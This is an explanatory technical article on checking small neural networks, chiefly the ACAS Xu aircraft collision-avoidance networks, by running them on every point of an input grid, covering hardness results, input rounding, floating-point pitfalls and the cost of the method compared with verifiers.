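# Verifying neural networks by tabulating their outputs on a grid

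## What does it mean to check a network against a table of its outputs?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, passes them through layers of weighted sums, and returns another list of numbers. Engineers who want to use one to steer an aircraft need to know that it never produces certain outputs. Most methods of checking this analyse the network's weights and layers, but tabulation uses only its inputs and outputs. An engineer runs the network once at every point of a grid laid over its possible inputs, stores the outputs, and then answers questions about the network by searching them. The method suits networks with few inputs, because the number of grid points multiplies with every input added. Most of the evidence about the method comes from a family of small networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

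### Networks, properties and queries

A network with d inputs and m outputs is a function f from ℝᵈ to ℝᵐ. Each unit inside it takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In the networks discussed here, that function is nearly always the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs are often scores, one for each action the system could take, and the system takes the action with the best score.

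A property is a statement about f that somebody wants to check. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, the MIT paper that proposed tabulation for ACAS Xu networks, write it in the form

for all x: P(x) ⇒ R(f(x)).

P defines a region of inputs, and R defines a set of acceptable outputs. For an aircraft, P might be "the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards us", and R might be "the network does not recommend carrying on as before". A query is one check of one property. Checking that a property holds for all inputs in the region is difficult because the region usually contains infinitely many inputs, and a test run covers only one.

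### What a verifier does, and why the work is hard

A verifier is a program that proves or refutes a property by analysing the network's internal computation. A complete verifier must end with either an input that violates the property or a proof that no such input exists, though in practice it may run out of time first. In the annual verifier competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

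The usual approach relies on the fact that every ReLU unit is either active, and passes its value on, or inactive, and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and standard linear programming can quickly determine whether that function can violate a linear property. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of this work by extending the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It lets a unit temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs it later, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when the same unit keeps needing repair. On ACAS Xu networks with 300 units, the paper reports nested splits at most 69 deep for the properties it settled.

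No known method does this well on every network, and there is reason to doubt that one exists, because finding a violating input is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but a fast general method for finding solutions would also solve every other problem in a huge class, and nobody has found such a method. Katz and colleagues stated the result, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in their proof. The part of the proof that shows hardness translates a logical formula into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, small groups of ReLU units imitate AND, OR and NOT, and the output reaches a target value only if some assignment makes the formula true. The original construction did not rule out intermediate inputs such as 0.5. Sälzer and Lange's replacement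 computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output.

Strictly, NP-completeness describes the search for a violation. Confirming that a property holds everywhere is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

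Several restrictions that look as if they should help turn out not to:

- **Noise in the weights.** One might suspect that hard networks depend on finely tuned numbers. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, added small random noise to every weight and proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network.
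- **Few inputs.** Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, measured difficulty by the number of inputs. Listing all the linear pieces of a network with ℓ layers of at most n units takes on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, and they proved that, under another standard assumption, no method does essentially better. If the number of layers may grow, the problem is NP-hard even with one input.
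- **Finite precision.** Computers do not handle real numbers, only numbers with a fixed count of bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, proved that the problem stays NP-complete for networks that run in such arithmetic.

In fixed-precision arithmetic a network has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could run it on all of them and get a complete table. But that table can be enormous. The translation from logic still works in fixed precision, because its building blocks need only the constants 0, ½ and 1 and enough bits to count the parts of the formula, and a formula with 50 variables already gives a network with 2⁵⁰ true-or-false input combinations. For richer properties that refer to individual bits, and with the number format as a separate part of the problem, Alsmann and colleagues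 classify the fixed-point version as PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems and probably harder.

All these results are worst-case, so a particular trained network may be easy to verify. Exact verification can be NP-hard even for a network with one input. A table over that input takes only as many runs as there are grid points, however deep the network is, but the table by itself does not settle the same question as exact verification.

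### The grid

If a network has two inputs, each between 0 and 10, its possible inputs form a square. If we draw that square on graph paper with lines one unit apart, the lines cross at 11 × 11 = 121 grid points. The distance between neighbouring lines is the spacing, h = 1. We make the table by running the network at each grid point and recording its outputs.

A grid point's cell is the box of inputs that lie nearer to it than to any other grid point. Here the cell is a square of side 1 centred on the point, cut off at the edge of the paper. Some authors instead call the printed squares cells, with a grid point at each corner, but in what follows a cell is the box around a point.

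The covering radius, r, is the largest distance from any input to its nearest grid point. An input at the center of a grid square is as far as possible from the grid points, half a unit away in each direction when the grid spacing h is 1. In the maximum norm, which measures distance by the larger of the two coordinate differences, r = h/2 = 0.5. In the Euclidean norm, which measures straight-line distance, r = h√2/2, or about 0.71, and for a network with d input variables it is h√d/2. Real inputs come in different units, such as feet and radians, so a single radius makes sense only after rescaling. If the grid spacing is uneven, the widest gap determines the radius.

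### What the table can support

Suppose that every stored output in the table satisfies the property. Three different conclusions are on offer, and a tiny example pulls them apart. Here is a network with one input and three ReLU units:

f(x) = 1000·max(0, x − 0.4) − 2000·max(0, x − 0.5) + 1000·max(0, x − 0.6)

Suppose a network's output is zero everywhere except between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, where it rises to 100 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero. The grid is the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the property to check is that the output never exceeds 1 for any input in that range.

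The weakest conclusion is that the output is at most 1 at the eleven grid points. Reading the table proves this.

The table supports a stronger conclusion about the snapped network (called an input-quantised network in the literature), which rounds every input to the nearest grid point and then runs f. The input 0.5, for example, becomes 0 or 1, and the output is 0 in both cases. The property holds exactly for every real input between 0 and 10, because each one is rounded to a grid point in the table. But the snapped network is a different function from f, so the guarantee applies to a real system only if that system does the rounding.

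The strongest conclusion is about the original network on all its inputs. Here it is false because f(0.5) = 100, which cannot be inferred from the table. Extending a conclusion from the grid points to the original network requires further information, such as a limit on how fast the output can change between grid points.

Katz and colleagues raised this gap when they compared Reluplex with an earlier method that checked a finite set of points around an input. They objected that such a check holds only if the finite set correctly represents the infinite one, whereas their verifier could rule out "irregularities hiding between the discrete points". The objection is sound for claims about the original network, but it does not apply to claims about the snapped network, which never computes anything between the points.

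Unlike a confirmation, a violation at a grid point inside the region P bears on all three conclusions. It refutes them all, because the point is an input of the original network and rounding leaves it unchanged.

### ACAS Xu

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the situation with some probability and bad outcomes carry a penalty. They solved the model by dynamic programming, which works backwards from later situations to earlier ones and gives every action a score in every situation.

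Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the resulting table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the scores varied smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180. That left 120 million grid points with five scores each, which still took up over 2 gigabytes. This was too much for certified avionics hardware, where they estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough. Sensor readings generally fall between grid points, so the system uses the scores at the nearest one.

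In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a single network with seven inputs to imitate the table. The network needed 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's space, and its preferred action differed from the table's at about 2% of the grid points. In measurements from 2018, it took about 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. To increase speed, the later paper divided the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each small network takes the five remaining inputs, and the total storage stayed about the same.

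The original training data are not public. Jia and Rinard rebuilt a comparable table from an open-source relative, HorizontalCAS, and its grid gives an idea of the scale:

| Input | Meaning | Grid values in Jia and Rinard's version |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 32, unevenly spaced, from 0 to 56,000 |
| θ | Angle to the intruder, relative to own heading | 41, evenly spaced, from −π to π |
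| ψ | Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | 41, evenly spaced, from −π to π |
| v_own | Own speed | 50, 100, 150, 200 |
| v_int | Intruder's speed | 50, 100, 150, 200 |
| τ | Seconds until loss of vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 (fixed for each network) |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | 5 (fixed for each network) |

Multiplying the first five rows gives 860,672 grid points for one network. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. In the networks used to test verifiers, the advisory with the lowest score is the recommended one.

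The networks became a test for verifiers because simulation could not settle whether they were safe. Engineers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous function, so they wrote ten properties to verify. One covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching, with both aircraft flying fast. In that case the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours altogether. Checking another property took more than four and a half days for 41 networks and timed out on four more. For a third, Reluplex found an input at which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Ladner and colleagues say the original times ranged from seconds to days, but verifiers have since become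 much faster. The 2026 competition still included the benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of property and network.

Running all 45 networks on the grid of the original table and storing their scores produces another table of 120 million grid points with five numbers each. These numbers differ slightly from the old ones because the networks only approximate the scores that dynamic programming produced. The check uses the new numbers because it is meant to verify the networks' own behaviour. The table's size also matters less than it did, since a table used for checking can stay on a workstation on the ground and doesn't have to fit in the aircraft's certified hardware.

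## How does the check become exact when every input is rounded to the grid?

Jia and Rinard handle inputs between grid points by changing the system rather than the check. They deploy the snapped network, which rounds every input to the grid, so the table already holds every output the system can produce.

### The rounding step

Call the set of grid points S, and let q be a function that sends every input to a point in S. The snapped network is then the function

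x ↦ f(q(x)).

The function q rounds each input separately. If the grid values of an input start at b and lie h apart, then

q(x) = h · round((x − b)/h) + b,

where "round" gives the nearest whole number. On the speed grid 50, 100, 150, 200, a speed of 130 becomes 150. If the grid values are unevenly spaced, q picks the nearest one from a list.

The formula can produce values outside the grid. For example, it maps a speed of 10 to 0, which is not one of the four tabulated speeds. An implementation has to move such inputs to the nearest end of the grid or reject them, because otherwise the network receives an input that nobody has checked.

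Jia and Rinard chose a grid that contains every point of the lookup table on which they trained the network. Rounding doesn't move those points, so training is identical with or without the rounding step, and they could add the step to a finished network. However, the system can no longer interpolate. Between grid points it repeats the scores of the nearest one, so the network serves only as a compressed form of the table. The accuracy lost depends on the grid spacing. A finer grid recovers some of the interpolation but has more points to check.

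### Why the check is exact

Take a property of the form P(x) ⇒ R(f(x)), and collect the grid points to which at least one input in the region P rounds:

S_P = {q(x) : P(x)}.

The check then runs f on every point in S_P, or looks up its stored output, and tests whether the output satisfies R. The property holds for the snapped network exactly when every point passes.

Suppose every point in S_P passes, and let x be any input in the region. By definition q(x) is in S_P, so the system's output at x, f(q(x)), satisfies R. The check is therefore sound, meaning that it never approves a false property. Now suppose that some point g in S_P fails. By definition some input x in the region rounds to g, so the system's output at x is f(g), which violates R, and x is a real counterexample. The check is therefore also complete, meaning that it never rejects a true property.

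The proof assumes only that f returns the same output whenever it gets the same input, so it holds for any number of layers and any type of unit. Jia and Rinard point out that the method would work unchanged on continuous-depth networks, which compute their output by solving a differential equation, whereas most verifiers would need considerable new work to handle them.

The proof assumes only that q always returns a grid point. But S_P has to be computed from the rounding function the system runs, which can differ slightly from ideal rounding. In Jia and Rinard's code, for example, the distance is first rounded to a multiple of 5, and a stored list then gives the grid value nearest to that multiple. The grid contains 500 and 510. Distances of 503 and 507 both become 505 in the first step, so they end up at the same grid value, although 503 is nearer to 500 and 507 is nearer to 510. This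 does no harm as long as the computation of S_P uses the same two steps.

For a box-shaped region, one can easily find S_P by rounding the lower and upper limits of each input, taking all the grid values from one to the other, and forming every combination. This gives S_P exactly, because rounding never reverses the order of two values. Other regions are defined by a condition that links several inputs, such as "the aircraft will pass within 500 feet of each other if neither turns". For these, one has to test each cell to see whether the region contains any input that rounds to the cell's grid point. If the test is inconclusive, including the grid point keeps the check sound, but the check may then reject a true property.

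### Sixty points or ninety?

Jia and Rinard tried the method on property 9 of the ten ACAS Xu properties. Verifiers usually take longest on this property, and its input limits fit the rebuilt table better than those of the others, some of which require much higher speeds. The property applies when the previous advisory was "weak right" and the two aircraft will lose vertical separation in five seconds. If an intruder is nearby, slightly to one side and heading towards the network's own aircraft, the network must switch to "strong left".

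The paper is inconsistent about that last requirement. Its definition of the property gives "strong left", but its account of the experiment says that the network should always advise "weak right", the previous advisory. The original property requires "strong left" to have the lowest score, because the original networks choose the advisory with the lowest score. The rebuilt networks follow HorizontalCAS, which Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) introduced in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, and choose the advisory with the highest score. Copying the original condition word for word would therefore test whether "strong left" is the worst option.

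Jia and Rinard count 60 grid points inside the region, out of 860,672. The distance values that Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, list for HorizontalCAS make it possible to repeat the count:

| Input | Limits in property 9 | Grid values inside the limits | Grid values in S_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 2,000 to 7,000 | 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 7,000 | the same five |
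| θ | −0.4 to −0.14 | −0.314, −0.157 | −0.471, −0.314, −0.157 |
| ψ | −3.141592 to −3.131592 | −π, if one ignores a gap of less than a millionth | −π |
| v_own | 100 to 150 | 100, 150 | the same two |
| v_int | 0 to 150 | 50, 100, 150 | the same three |

The third column gives 5 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 60, which matches the paper. The fourth gives 5 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 90, which is not in the paper but follows from its definition of S_P.

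The difference comes from the angle to the intruder. Its grid values are π/20, or about 0.157, apart. The limit of −0.4 is 0.086 away from −0.314 but only 0.071 away from −0.471, so it rounds to −0.471, which lies outside the region. So does every angle between −0.4 and about −0.393. If an intruder appears at −0.395, the aircraft follows the advisory that the network computes for −0.471, which a check of the 60 points doesn't cover. Such a check can therefore pass even when the property is false. The affected strip makes up less than 3% of the region's range of angles, but an exact check has to cover it. Adding the 30 missing points takes little extra work, because Jia and Rinard also ran their networks on the whole grid, which includes those points.

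The same problem is worse for the intruder's heading. The only grid value near the region is −π (−3.14159265…), which is just below the property's lower limit of −3.141592. A program that keeps only the grid points inside the limits finds none, and the property passes because there is nothing to test. Jia and Rinard evidently did not filter this way, since they found 60 points. Using S_P avoids the problem, because every heading in the region rounds to −π.

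A failure at a grid point outside the region can come from the rounding rather than the original network. Suppose the network advises something other than "strong left" at −0.471. Property 9 doesn't apply at that angle, so the original network may still satisfy the property throughout the region. The snapped network violates it, because it uses the advisory for −0.471 when the intruder is at −0.395. A designer can fix this by adding −0.4 to the grid, so that no angle in the region rounds to a value outside it.

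### Which properties the table can settle

Property 9 is an input-output rule, the most common kind. The condition R can be any test a program can run on the stored numbers, including "one of these two advisories" or a nonlinear formula, while many verifiers accept only linear conditions. For rules about the scores themselves, the table must store all five scores, not just the winning advisory.

Local robustness is a rule of the same form. It requires that every input within a small distance δ of a given input x₀ leads to the same advisory, so the region P is a small box or ball around x₀. Rounding sometimes guarantees this for the snapped network. For example, all angles within 0.07 of −0.157 round to −0.157, so if the other inputs stay fixed, the advisory cannot change, whatever the network computes. But near the boundary between two cells, a tiny change in the input can switch the system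 from one stored output to another.

Global robustness requires that whenever any two inputs lie within δ of each other, their scores differ by at most ε. To prove this, a verifier has to reason about two copies of the network together. With a table, if δ is smaller than the width of every cell, two such inputs always lie in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the check only has to compare each grid point with its neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A point has at most 3⁵ − 1 = 242 neighbours when there are five input dimensions. For Jia and Rinard's grid, that gives at most about 104 million pairs, and each comparison uses only stored numbers.

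Checking monotonicity takes even fewer comparisons. An engineer might require that the score for "clear of conflict" never falls as the intruder gets farther away. For each combination of the other inputs, the engineer goes through the 32 distances in order and compares each score with the next. Rounding never reverses the order of two distances, so the result holds for the snapped network at all real distances.

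A table also shows how often a property fails, since one can count the failing points. For networks whose internal values are rounded to fixed-point numbers, Downing, Eiers and colleagues use symbolic analysis to count the misclassified inputs in a neighbourhood. To estimate the share of the region that the failing points in a table represent, one should weight each point by the part of its cell that lies inside the region. The 30 extra points in property 9 are a third of S_P, but they represent less than 3% of the region's volume.

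The check does not cover statements about a whole encounter, such as "the aircraft never collide", because those depend on how the aircraft move after each advisory.

### Using the same arithmetic

The proof assumes that f always gives the same output for the same input. In practice, f is a program that uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. As a result, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and the same network can give slightly different scores on two machines.

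A property proved for real numbers can fail in a program that rounds. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Over the real numbers, the function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this gap. They built networks that detect features of the machine running them, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested.

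One remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers, which are designed to account for floating-point arithmetic, on a benchmark of 912 pieces of neural network code. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues established the right answers for the benchmark's mathematical and activation functions by brute force. A function of a single 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion inputs, so a computer can try them all.

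If engineers build the table by running the deployed program on the deployed hardware, the table contains the same outputs that the system will produce, including rounding errors, so they don't need to model the arithmetic. If the network behaves differently on the target machine, the difference would also appear in the table, because the network receives only grid points as inputs and the table covers all of them.

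The guarantee then depends on the table and the aircraft using the same arithmetic. Jia and Rinard state that the table must come from the target implementation or an accurate simulation of it, and that the program must be deterministic. Their experiment ran in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on a workstation, so strictly speaking its result applies only to that program.

Batching can break the condition without anyone noticing. Jia and Rinard ran the network on many grid points at once because this is much faster, but an aircraft evaluates one situation at a time. A numerical library may add numbers in a different order for a large batch than for a single input, which can change the last digits of a score. This usually doesn't affect the advisory, but it can when two advisories are almost tied. Building the table with single inputs is safest. If engineers can instead show that no score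 differs by more than ε between batched and single-input runs, then any advisory that leads by more than 2ε is the same in both, and only the closer cases need another run on the target machine.

If the aircraft rounds an angle by recomputing the grid value from the formula, the result may differ in the last digit from the value used for the table, and the network then receives an input that was never tested. To prevent this, q returns a position in a list and the system reads the grid value from that list, as Jia and Rinard's code does for distances.

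### Uses since 2021

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, use the same construction to correct networks as well as check them. They require the system to give the same advisory as the original lookup table at every grid point. They trained 40 small networks for HorizontalCAS and nine for VerticalCAS, and compared them with the tables at about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points respectively. On average, the networks matched the tables at 99.65% of the points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. The researchers put the remaining points in a small correction table. In operation, the system rounds each input to the nearest grid point, looks it up in the correction table, and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system matches the original table at every grid point, and Christensen and colleagues claim full correctness only on the grid.

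They describe the rounding as a deliberate departure from the original table-based systems, which they say interpolate between grid points. But Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, say that ACAS Xu itself uses the nearest table entry. Julian and Kochenderfer also use the nearest entry when they plot the advisories of their VerticalCAS table. If Boniol and colleagues are right, a network with rounded inputs handles points between grid points just as the system it replaces does. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applies rounding to the state of the whole encounter as it develops, which is a harder problem.

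Boniol and colleagues also compared the lookup tables point by point with five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks. The networks matched the table at 92% to 99% of the points where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where its advisory is a turn. Some of this disagreement may come from the tables rather than the networks, because the networks imitate an early prototype whose table had 120 million points in all, while the tables in this comparison have nearly 90 million for each of the five previous advisories. Even so, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Most points need no manoeuvre, so a network can score well overall and still be wrong in many of the situations where a collision is possible.

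## What does the table cost, and after how many queries does it pay off?

A table replaces repeated analysis with one large computation in advance. Whether it saves time depends on how long that computation takes, how long each query takes, and how many queries an engineer runs before the network changes.

### The cost model

If the grid has N points and one run of the network takes t seconds, building the table takes B = N·t seconds. The table takes up N times as much storage as one output. The time for one table query, T, grows with the number of points the query reads.

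A verifier needs no table, but it takes V seconds for every query. After Q queries the verifier has used QV seconds and the table B + QT seconds, building included. The table is cheaper when B + QT < QV, which rearranges to

Q > B / (V − T).

The right-hand side is the break-even number of queries. If V is no larger than T, the table never saves time. Usually T is tiny compared with V, so the break-even number is close to B/V, the number of verifier runs that would take as long as building the table.

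On the 860,672-point grid that Jia and Rinard used, five scores of 4 bytes each make 20 bytes per point, or about 17 megabytes in total. The table doesn't need to store the inputs themselves, because the place of an entry already identifies its grid point. If we number the values of each input from 0 and call the five numbers i₁ to i₅, in the order distance, angle, heading, own speed, intruder's speed, the entry sits at position

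26,896·i₁ + 656·i₂ + 16·i₃ + 4·i₄ + i₅.

Looking up one grid point takes this small calculation and one read.

An engineer who only needs to know which advisory wins can store one byte per point instead of 20. This shrinks the table to 0.86 megabytes, but the engineer can no longer use it to answer questions about the scores. Jia and Rinard's version of the system has 35 combinations of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so a full set of tables at 20 bytes per point would take about 600 megabytes. A table with 120 million points, as many as the original lookup table, would take 2.4 gigabytes at the same 20 bytes per point.

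### The 2021 measurements

Jia and Rinard trained two networks for property 9, the rule that a nearby intruder must make the system switch to "strong left". The small network has five hidden layers of 50 units and the large one has seven hidden layers of 100. They compared tabulation with ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, and measured these times in seconds:

| Task | Small network | Large network |
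|---|---|---|
| Run the network at all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 | 0.866 |
| Run it only at the 60 points counted for property 9 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Check property 9 with ReluVal | 0.622 | 171.239 |

They did not time a query on a stored table. Reading 60 entries should take less time than running the network 60 times, so 0.002 seconds is a safe upper limit for T. The break-even number of queries is then 0.384 / (0.622 − 0.002), or about 0.62, for the small network and 0.866 / (171.239 − 0.002), or about 0.005, for the large one. Both are below one, so the table saves time from the first query.

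The table's advantage is narrow for the small network and much larger for the large one. By my count of the connections in each design, the large network has about 61,000 weights, nearly six times the small one's 10,500. The table took 2.3 times as long to build for the large network as for the small one, while ReluVal took 275 times as long to check it. Building time grows with the amount of arithmetic in one run of the network, but a verifier's time can rise much faster because it may have to split the problem into many cases.

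Jia and Rinard report a speedup of tens of thousands of times over ReluVal. That figure holds for the large network when one runs only the 60 relevant points (171.239 / 0.002 ≈ 86,000). For the small network, the same comparison gives a speedup of 311 times. If the time to run the whole grid is counted against a single query, the speedup falls to 198 times for the large network and 1.6 times for the small one.

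The times for the full grid come from untuned, off-the-shelf PyTorch code that processes many points together. Jia and Rinard report that the enumeration ran on a single processor core, while ReluVal used several. For the large network, that means about 60 billion multiplications a second, which is very high for one core, so it would be safer to time a sample of runs on one's own machine before planning a bigger table. The rounding step added about 2% to the running time. The measurements exclude the time to check whether each point lies in the region and whether its output is acceptable, which is small for simple conditions like those of property 9.

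Batching affects the time needed to build the table more than any of these factors. Running 60 points took 0.002 seconds, or 33 microseconds per point, while the full grid took about half a microsecond per point for the small network and one microsecond for the large one. Most of the 0.002 seconds is probably the fixed time needed to start a computation, since both networks took equally long on the 60 points. An engineer who builds the table one input at a time, to reproduce the aircraft's arithmetic exactly, repeats that startup at every point. If each single run took as long as the batch of 60, the whole grid would take 29 minutes. The table would then break even with ReluVal after about 10 queries for the large network and about 2,800 for the small one. Running the grid in batches and repeating only the close decisions one at a time avoids most of this extra time.

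### What the two methods prove

The speedups apply only if an engineer deploys the snapped network, because ReluVal was timed on proofs about the original network and the table on proofs about the snapped one.

A verifier is awkward to apply to that network. It would have to either analyse the rounding step, which makes the output jump at every cell boundary, or prove the property for the original network over a region containing every grid point in S_P. The second approach is sound, but if the original network violates the property somewhere between the grid points, it can reject a snapped network that satisfies it.

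### Against current verifiers

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2018. Jia and Rinard cite a verifier from 2020 that needed 1.7 hours for property 7 of the ACAS Xu set. In the 2025 competition, the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found a violation of what appears to be the same property in 6.4 seconds, including about 6 seconds of start-up. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists running times for all 186 combinations of property and network. It identifies the combinations only by number, but their order and results match the ten original properties. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186.

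On property 9, nnenum took 2.94 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.26. These times evidently include start-up, which the organisers measured at 0.9 and 6.0 seconds on trivial networks. The analysis therefore took a little over 2 seconds with either tool.

Many queries are easier. In 2017, Reluplex took nearly eight hours to prove that 42 networks obey the rule about an intruder almost straight ahead. In 2025, nnenum took about 49 seconds for the same 42 networks. Roughly 38 of those seconds were start-up time, which leaves about a quarter of a second of analysis per network.

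To redo the break-even calculation, we need to know how long it takes to build a table for the competition's networks. They have six hidden layers of 50 units, so one run should take longer than a run of Jia and Rinard's small network but less time than a run of their large one. The lowest estimate below uses their grid and the small network's speed, and comes to 0.384 seconds. The highest uses the density of the original lookup table, about 2.7 million points per network, and the large network's speed, and comes to 2.7 seconds. The time to query the table is small enough to ignore.

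| Verifier and query | Seconds per query | Queries needed, table built in 0.384 s | Queries needed, table built in 2.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum, property 9, with start-up | 2.94 | 1 | 1 |
| nnenum, property 9, analysis only | 2.04 | 1 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, property 9, with start-up | 8.26 | 1 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN, property 9, analysis only | 2.26 | 1 | 2 |
| nnenum, intruder ahead, with start-up | 1.16 | 1 | 3 |
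| nnenum, intruder ahead, analysis only | 0.26 | 2 | 11 |

If the verifier restarts for each query, the full start-up time counts every time. A tool that stayed loaded and worked through a list would start up only once, but Ladner and colleagues still mention batch processing only as an idea for future competitions. Start-up times are also falling for some tools. CORA's, for example, fell from 10.9 seconds in 2025 to 1.0 in 2026, while α,β-CROWN's fell from 6.0 to 5.6.

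These figures are rough because the machines differ. In the competition, nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors and α,β-CROWN had a graphics processor, while Jia and Rinard report using one core for the table. Building the table would also be faster on a larger machine, because the grid points are independent. A slower build would raise the number of queries needed. If it takes 29 minutes because every input runs separately, the table needs about 590 queries like property 9 to overtake nnenum when nnenum's start-up time is counted, or about 840 when it is excluded.

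For networks this small, a table still saves time overall within a handful of queries if the engineer can build it in batches. But it saves only a second or two over nnenum, compared with almost three minutes at the first query over ReluVal on the large network. Such a small saving is rarely a good enough reason to give up a proof about the original network.

The table is also easier to build, since it needs only a loop around the network, while a competitive verifier used to be a long research project. This gap is narrowing too. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool, and it came second in the 2026 competition.

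The table may have a larger advantage on queries that compare several runs of a network. The 2026 competition introduced a specification format that can express such queries, and added 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks. Their time limits add up to 1.4 hours, or about 100 seconds each. With a table, one pass over the stored scores checks whether the whole snapped network is monotonic in one input.

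### Queries that cover a region

A query about a single situation takes one lookup, but a query about a region has to read every entry in S_P. That is 90 entries for property 9 and up to 860,672 for a property that covers the whole grid. If memory delivers 10 gigabytes a second, reading the whole 17-megabyte table takes about 2 milliseconds, and reading the 2.4-gigabyte table takes about a quarter of a second. The longer time starts to matter when a program runs thousands of queries, for instance to find the largest region in which a property holds.

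An index shortens such scans by storing summaries of many entries. Take a network with one input and eight grid points:

| Grid point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Largest output in the pair | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Largest output in the group of four | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Outputs above 5 so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

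The second and third rows of numbers, together with the overall maximum of 7, form a tree. The index stores each maximum once, with four for the pairs, two for the groups of four and one for the whole grid. To check whether the output stays at or below 6 from point 2 to point 6, we read the output at point 2, which is 5, the maximum for points 3 and 4, which is 6, and the maximum for points 5 and 6, which is 4. The largest of these is 6, so the property holds, and we have read three numbers instead of five. The saving grows with the grid, and for 1,024 points in a row, no range requires more than about 20 reads.

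To check lower limits, the tree also stores minima. For a rule such as "strong left must win", the program can compute the margin at each grid point (the score for "strong left" minus the best other score) and store the smallest margin in each block. A block passes if its smallest margin is positive. Storing the minimum and maximum of each of the five scores supports more kinds of query, but the results can be inconclusive. If "strong left" ranges from 2 to 9 within a block and "weak left" from 1 to 8, "strong left" may still win at every point, and the program has to look inside the block to find out.

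With one input, the tree adds almost as many numbers as there are outputs. With d inputs, if each block combines two neighbours along every input, it has 2ᵈ parts, and each kind of summary adds about 1/(2ᵈ − 1) of the original storage. For five inputs that fraction is 1/31, so the minima and maxima of all five scores add roughly 1.1 megabytes to the original 17.

The last row of the example counts the outputs above 5 from the start of the grid up to each point. To find how many there are from point 2 to point 6, we subtract the count at point 1 from the count at point 6. This gives 1 − 0 = 1, so the property "at most 5" is false in this range. Checking a range this way takes two reads, however long the range is.

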